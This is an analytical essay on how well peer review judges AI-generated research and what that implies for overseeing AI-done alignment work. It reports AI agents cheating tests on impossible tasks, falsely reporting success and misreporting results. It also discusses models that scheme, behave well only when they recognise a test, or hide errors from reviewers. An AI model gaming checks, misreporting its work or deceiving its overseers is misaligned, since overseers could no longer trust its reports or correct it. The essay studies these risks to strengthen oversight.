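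The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores were about the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The human ideas may not have been the best the researchers had, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with theirs on the spot.

The AI ideas had been heavily selected. The model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Even a perfect judge could expect to pick an idea only 2.75 standard deviations above average from 200, compared with 3.62 from 4,000.

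The judge was another prompt to the same model. Si and colleagues first tested it on ICLR papers rewritten as proposals, where it picked the accepted paper out of a pair 71.4% of the time. On the study's own ideas, it separated those that experts had put in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts did little better at predicting each other's judgments, at 56.1%. Testing the judge on ideas that had already become finished papers was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on new ones.

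In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out the ideas. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea.

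| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

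Part of the drop was probably due to chance in the initial scores. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had an average initial score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below the average of 5.1 for all human ideas. Measured from the full-study averages, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by about 1 point relative to those of the human ideas, instead of 1.8.

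The rest of the drop seems to come from reviewers giving untested ideas the benefit of the doubt. Many had written that an idea would be exciting if the experiments worked. Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver. One called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Another planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the study used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

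An idea's initial score barely predicted the finished project's score. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With about 20 ideas in each group, the true correlations could be moderate. But if they are close to zero, picking the top-rated idea out of thousands is hardly better than picking one at random.

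*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) broadens the question by comparing the whole range of AI ideas with the ideas behind published human papers. This could reveal gaps that people would miss when rating ideas one at a time. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still lists using experimental results to improve later ideas as an open problem.

### AI-written papers in blind review

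Some AI systems now take a research project from idea to finished paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. With the organizers' permission, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones.

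One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Lu and colleagues then withdrew it as planned. It was the first widely reported case of its kind, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three papers each had that chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. People had also selected the system's most promising work at each stage. Lu and colleagues judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's standard.

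To track progress across many more papers, Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer and tested it against ICLR's decisions. For 2025 papers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%, the same as for a second human committee at NeurIPS in 2021. But the AI reviewer was less accurate on rejected papers, while the human committee was less accurate on accepted ones. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and the human committee accepted only 17% of those that the first committee had rejected.

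This difference matters if most AI-written papers are weak. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and a conference would want 100 of them.

| | Wanted papers accepted | Unwanted papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 83 | 468 | 15% |
| Human committee | 48 | 153 | 24% |

A stricter cutoff would reduce the AI reviewer's false acceptances, at the cost of losing more good papers.

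Lu and colleagues found that an AI reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system ran on newer language models. Newer models probably write better papers, but they may also write in a style that an AI reviewer prefers. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection to using acceptances as evidence. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by submitting to only one venue and reporting all three results. Kirgis and colleagues also mention Intology's system Zochi, which had a paper accepted at the main ACL language-processing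 conference in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers.

The Agents4Science conference in October 2025 required every paper to have an AI system as its main author, and it made its selection process public. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI models first scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 then went to a human expert, and the organizers accepted 48.

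The three models differed widely in how strictly they scored papers. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the papers that experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.7 points, and GPT-5's by 0.9. Gemini described one paper as "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favorable results. No expert read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had scored below 4, so we don't know how many of those were good.

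Bianchi and colleagues also checked references automatically and found that 56% of submissions had at least one that looked invented. The check searches the web for titles, so it will also flag some real references.

AI systems did at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human help, but 14.9% is only seven papers, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. AI did more than half of the work at every stage for almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

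### Asking the people who know the question best

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data encounters data unlike what it was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to powerful processors. A researcher from each original team then reviewed the agents' paper on that team's question.

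Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought their initial hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the data-detection project, the agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

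Another AI agent reviewed each draft the two agents wrote, and over about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the same problems as the human reviewers, including the leap that Nguyen criticized. But it listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

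The agents also gave too much weight to the most favorable of several outside AI reviewing tools they could use. That tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kim and colleagues, who built a competing tool, found that 59.8% of the Stanford tool's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 95.5% of their own tool's.

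Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to train better research agents, since the reviews consistently rejected these weak papers. They add that two bad papers can't settle this, because a program that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The agents did not try to fool their reviewers. They dropped attractive claims that the data didn't support, and the main agent caught five cases in which helper agents misreported results. This is reassuring, but the agents only read the reviews. The experiment didn't train them to get higher scores, and that training is how they would have learned to exploit shared errors.

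The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their choices. A second run of the data-detection project, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same failures. Unlike the first run, it found a real dataset to work with and used up its budget, in just over two days, instead of leaving much of it unused.

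### Learning research judgment from data

Another approach is to train the judge on citations instead of review scores. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

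Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly better than the much larger GPT-5.4. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score only 25%. It scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended and 88.5% on picking the paper with higher ICLR review scores. Training still helped when both papers shared an author or covered closely related topics, so the model had learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

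Pairs with large differences in citations are easier to judge than the choices a committee faces, so these results don't mean that the model judges papers better than reviewers do. The model also reads only the abstract, so it can't check whether the reported findings are true.

That weakness matters more in the second half of the study, where Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge to train a system that proposes ideas. The system wrote several ideas for each prompt, and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Three leading AI models preferred the trained system's ideas to the untrained system's 81.5% of the time.

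Much of this improvement may have come from learning to produce ideas that AI models rate highly. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the new ideas still won 73.0% of the time. If 50% means no improvement, training with this judge produced nearly three-quarters of the gain. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The study of executed ideas gives reason to doubt ratings made before any experiment.

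Citations are a more consistent target than review scores because everyone who counts them correctly gets the same number. But a new idea has no citations yet, so the system trains against a model's prediction of them, and that prediction can contain shared errors of its own. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) cites several other recent attempts to teach models research judgment, including one that learns from institutional records in the social sciences.

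Experimental results are a clearer target than reviews for models that judge new ideas. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how well an idea will work, using papers with known results, and cite a 2025 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues on predicting the outcomes of AI experiments. If two methods are compared on the same test, anyone who runs it properly should nearly always find the same winner. A prediction may be wrong, but a developer can check it by running the experiment.

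| Target | Do careful judges get the same answer? | How a system could score well without doing valuable research |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | Often not | Persuasive writing, fashionable topics |
| Number of citations | Yes, but only years later | Popular topics, claims that sound important |
| Result of a fixed experiment | Nearly always | Methods that work only on that test |
| Formal proof | Yes | True but unimportant theorems |

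Kirgis and colleagues list many experimental tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, and report that AI agents have beaten human experts on some of them. Their own experiment suggests that this success doesn't automatically carry over to questions where the researcher must also decide what to test.

### More papers than reviewers can judge

AI systems can also make review less effective by producing too many papers. Lu and colleagues warn that these systems could overwhelm reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature. Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-generated submissions to worsen peer review's existing problems.

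An increase in weak submissions can raise the share of accepted papers that are weak, even when reviewers reject nearly all of the weak ones. If a conference gets 10,000 strong papers and 10,000 weak ones, and accepts 50% of the strong papers and 5% of the weak ones, then 9% of the 5,500 accepted papers are weak. If AI systems add 40,000 weak papers and reviewers accept the same percentages, the conference accepts another 2,000 weak papers, and a third of all accepted papers are weak. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, reviewing the extra papers takes 240,000 hours. In practice, tired reviewers would probably make more mistakes.

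Because review is inconsistent, resubmission gives a good paper another chance after an unlucky rejection, but it also helps weak papers get in. If each committee independently has a 5% chance of accepting a certain weak paper, its author needs 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of success. Few people would revise and submit a bad paper that many times, but at 25 cents per AI rewrite, the 13 revisions would cost $3.25.

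## What peer review shows about overseeing AI research

Some AI developers want AI systems to do much of their safety research, with people judging the results. This would mainly be *alignment research*, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The plan depends on research being easier to judge than to do, and peer review offers a great deal of evidence on how well people judge research they didn't do.

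### The case for delegating research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable enough to do alignment research and having people focus on evaluating its work. He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many areas. For example, soccer fans can tell which team is ahead without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

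Applied to research, the argument has four premises:

1. To get good research from AI, people only need to judge it.
2. Judging research takes less skill or effort than producing it.
3. Peer review and similar institutions show that people can judge research well enough.
4. People can judge AI systems' research in the same way.

Leike cautioned that examples from other fields don't prove the principle for alignment research, and that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. But he also pointed out that if the principle were false, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, because nobody could tell whether the solution was any good. He made the same claim about academic research in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and about alignment research in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit.

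### Leike's figures for NeurIPS

Leike's evidence from academic research is the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. He estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take 12 hours, or about 1% as long. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and he wrote that they agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated as orals or spotlights. He called this "incredibly high" and much higher than the 70% to 80% agreement among people who rated answers from OpenAI's models.

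The figure of 77% agreement between committees is correct, but it falls within the range that Leike gives for OpenAI's raters. Committees that accepted papers at random would have agreed on 65% of them, so the real committees got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If OpenAI's raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement would be halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

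The 94% doesn't measure what Leike says it does. It seems to be 100% minus the 5.8% disagreement that Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated for a conference that accepted only orals and spotlights. Their counts of decisions give 5.4%. By those counts, the committees agreed on 834 of 882 papers, but 831 of these were papers that neither committee had picked as an oral or spotlight. Two committees picking papers at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time. When one committee picked a paper as an oral or spotlight, the other rejected it about half the time.

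Reviewers spend about 1% as much time on a paper as its authors do, yet they agree with each other more often than chance, so their reviews carry some information. Leike concluded from this that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS. But agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct, and a developer who relies on a safety result needs it to be correct.

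### Cheap judgments and accurate ones

People overseeing AI research would have to notice when a whole line of research is missing, as well as judge the papers that exist. Reviewers assess the papers they receive, while authors and funders decide which questions to study. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers could reject the AI agents' papers, but rejecting them didn't produce the better papers the agents might have written.

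Reviewers can be quick partly because nobody holds them to a high standard. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disputed Leike's principle in 2022, argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem in it carried a death sentence. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if errors carried the same penalty. Christiano is right that a fair comparison holds authors and reviewers to the same standard. But a developer needs to know how often reviewers are wrong. Reviewers can be better at judging papers than at writing them and still miss most of the major errors, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did.

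Peer review is also poor evidence that judging research takes less skill than doing it. Reviewers are peers, so they can usually do the kind of work they judge, unlike a soccer fan judging professional players. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Physicists might be in the same position if AI systems produced string theory beyond the level of any human expert.

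Wentworth also objected to the way people often cite NP problems as mathematical support for the principle. These problems are a biased sample, because their solutions are easy to check by definition. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

Christiano replied that the customer can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop. Journals could similarly refuse theorems without a formal proof. This works when the customer knows they can't tell whether a program stops, but a deceptive author would try to make a bad program look obviously good. Christiano expected that a critic could then point out the trick and that people could easily confirm it. As evidence, he cited a contest for code with hidden malicious behavior, where laypeople can quickly recognize the trick once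 shown it. Wentworth answered that people mostly wouldn't notice the cases where this fails, and that juries often can't tell which lawyer is right.

Evidence from peer review suggests that how much criticism helps depends on the kind of flaw. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was easy to confirm. But few NeurIPS area chairs changed their minds after reading another committee's reviews of the same paper. AI critics are therefore likely to help most with mistakes that someone can demonstrate.

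In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later suggested that the underlying dispute is over whether checking solutions is generally easy, because if it is, people could delegate almost anything. One reader objected that Christiano claimed only that checking is *easier* than producing. A refrigerator may have flaws its buyer never notices and still be better than any the buyer could build. That is a good reason to buy it, but a safety result may be better than anything the developer could have produced alone and still be wrong.

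### Which research people judge well

Peer review is better at screening out weak work than at ranking good work, as the ESA and NeurIPS experiments showed. Screening alone could be useful for AI research, because a developer can discard good papers and have the system write more. But reviewers mostly screen out work that looks weak, and AI systems can make almost any work look competent. The planted-error studies tested whether reviewers notice serious mistakes in competent-looking work.

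Carlsmith expects some types of research to be harder to judge than others. Research that aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a fixed test, is the easiest. What he calls normal science, where experiments or mathematics constrain the answer, is harder. He is most worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. In alignment, this includes describing how a future AI system might become dangerous and combining many results into a *safety case*, an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

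Under this definition, research is conceptual if nobody can test it by the time they have to judge it, however much abstract thought went into it. Carlsmith counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because it made predictions that physicists could test.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating it. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that this optimism needs qualifying, since committees disagreed on about half of the papers they accepted, even though most machine learning papers are normal science by this definition. The good record in physics or biology comes largely from years of further experiments, most of which happen after a reviewer has to decide.

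Some readers objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. One had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals and found very different numbers, so someone had to work out what each study had measured. Carlsmith accepts that empirical research needs such thinking, but argues that further measurements can correct it, whereas in conceptual research they can't do so in time.

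### How judging AI research differs from peer review

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a developer that uses each generation of AI systems to help judge whether the next is safe. The table compares that situation with ordinary peer review.

| | Peer review in science | Safety research by AI |
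|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wrong acceptance | Usually wasted effort | Possibly the release of a dangerous system |
| Honesty of authors | Reviewers mostly assume it | Developers have to test for it |
| Independence of errors | Partial, across many research groups | Weaker, if copies of one model do the work |
| Number of papers | Limited by researchers' time | Limited mainly by computing budgets |
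| Time to correct mistakes | Often years | Perhaps only until the next system's release |

Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so they depend on authors to report them truthfully. Carlsmith compares this with checking an employee's code for bugs. A manager's check may catch innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so it is adequate only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems haven't earned this trust. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts on such a task. Impossible tasks create an unusually strong incentive to cheat, but a research question with no good answer may create a similar one.

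An AI system can mislead reviewers without being dishonest. If its developer trains it on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. The system may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system testing whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, which they call *scheming*. The system names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

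Shared errors are especially dangerous when a developer combines many results. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Ten papers then report favorable results, each twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system would get favorable results as often as a safe one. Allowing for that possibility, the overall chance of scheming is about 9%, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Every paper could be correct given the assumption, and every reviewer could be right to accept it, but it would still be a mistake to count the ten papers as separate evidence.

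AI researchers are easier to evaluate than human ones in some respects. A developer can run an AI researcher thousands of times, test how it behaves in different situations, read its records and try to interpret what happens inside it. A journal can't do any of this with its authors. Carlsmith hopes to use such evidence to predict whether a system that does good work where people can check it also does so where they can't. The method fails if the system behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

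By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he argued that people will be able to follow the work of the first AI systems that match human alignment researchers, because it is in their own field. He also reported that much effort in 2025 had brought little progress on supervising AI in difficult tasks with no clear standard of success. His argument that people can follow the work applies only while AI systems produce the kind of work that human experts do. Even then, those experts would have to read far more of it than they do now, and their reviews of ordinary papers are already unreliable.

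### Scientific progress despite noisy review

The same evidence could instead suggest that people overseeing AI research don't need reliable verdicts. Science has made enormous progress even though its reviewers miss errors and often disagree.

This argument depends on what corrects the mistakes, and reviewers do only a small part of the correcting. Researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so one committee's decision is seldom final. Other researchers try to build on published results, companies try to make products from them, and some of the results turn out not to work. Rival groups start from different assumptions and have a reason to look for each other's mistakes.

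Science can be slow to correct its errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists gave up this idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They add that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test, and that a field can become less credible over time.

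How much later correction helps in AI research depends on how fast it is compared with the decisions that rely on the research. Suppose other researchers find half of the remaining errors in a body of work every two years. When a developer relies on the work after three months, 92% of the original errors will remain. If AI made correction ten times faster, only 42% would remain after three months. But if AI also let the developer release the next system ten times sooner, 92% would remain at release.

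This kind of correction has worked on AI systems so far. Leike reports that Anthropic's models behaved better over 2025 on tests in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Simple changes to training had reduced one serious type of misbehavior to almost zero by September. Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers can run experiments at the speed of computers, whereas biologists must wait for cells to grow.

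However, Leike says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the process could fail with more capable systems, since the first clear sign of a mistake might be the harm it causes. Even a small chance of such a mistake adds up if each generation of AI helps to approve the next. If developers have an independent 5% chance of approving a dangerous system in each generation, they have about a 40% chance of approving at least one over ten generations.

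The argument from scientific progress is strong for research whose failures are visible and do limited damage. An AI-designed training method that doesn't work will waste some computing power before someone discards it. The argument is much weaker for deciding whether to release a system that could do irreversible damage, because science can correct mistakes only if people survive them and have time to learn from them.

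### Practical consequences

Developers can split a judgment into parts, but each part needs its own test. Asking reviewers to score soundness and significance separately isn't enough, since they agree no better on such criteria than on overall scores. A specific test can catch errors that reviewers miss, such as the statistical errors that psychology's reviewers left in and a program could have found. For a paper about detecting deceptive AI systems, someone could check whether the code produces the published numbers, whether the method detects a model deliberately trained to deceive, and how often it wrongly flags an honest one.

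People still have to judge whether the method will work on a more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the task still helps if the remaining judgments are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research. They also point out that existing methods for splitting up judgments have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on the same assumptions.

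Repeating a judgment independently also helps, within limits. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers, 100 of them good, and each committee accepts 48% of the good papers and 17% of the bad ones, the rates used earlier for a NeurIPS committee. The developer keeps only the papers that every committee accepts. In the last column, 45 of the 900 bad papers have a flaw that no committee can detect, so committees accept them as often as good papers. Each committee's overall acceptance rate stays the same.

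| Committees | Good papers kept | Share of kept papers that are good, independent errors | Same share, with 45 invisible flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 23 | 47% | 43% |
| 3 | 11 | 71% | 58% |
| 6 | 1 | 98% | 69% |

If reviewers' errors are independent, a developer can get almost any accuracy by discarding enough papers. But if some flaws are invisible to every reviewer, the share of good papers among those kept never rises above 69%, however many committees judge them. Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times, but replications by the same model will share many of its errors. AI reviewers from three companies overlapped heavily, so developers should look for reviewers that differ in training and methods as well as company. Reviewers should also record their verdicts before discussing them, since discussion made members of each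 NIH panel agree more with one another but did not bring separate panels closer together.

Developers should report disagreement among reviewers, not only a final verdict. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, 24 papers each had two committees that were internally unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A developer who saw only one committee's reviews would have thought the decision was clear. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3.

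So reviewers' warnings need different treatment from their votes. NeurIPS would have examined 3 papers if it had required both committees to raise an ethical concern, and 42 if a concern from either had been enough. Many of the extra concerns may have been unfounded. But when a wrong acceptance could be disastrous, investigating 39 possible false alarms does much less harm than missing one real problem, so a single specific objection should hold up approval until someone resolves it.

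Where possible, developers should judge research by its results instead of by opinions about it. Experts' ratings of AI-generated research ideas barely predicted how the finished projects would turn out, so a modest experiment may be worth more than another round of reviews. Leike points to areas of alignment where researchers can already measure progress. One measure, *performance gap recovered*, applies when a weaker model supervises a stronger one:

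gap recovered = (strong model's score with weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 81% with weak supervision and 90% with correct answers, researchers have recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%. Anyone who runs the same test properly should get about the same result. But researchers can only calculate this where they have the correct answers, and they have to assume the method will work as well where they don't. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the problem will grow when AI systems start to invent the measures too, because a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relies on it.

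Developers can test their reviewers in the same way. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent discoveries out of an AI system's training data, then checking whether people from outside the field can use the system to reach the same results. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether AI helps people find them, which would extend the *BMJ*'s method to the conceptual work that worries him most. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team direct an AI system to hide errors in a collection of safety papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The errors the second team missed would show developers which kinds of mistake their review process lets through, before they rely on it to approve a new system.
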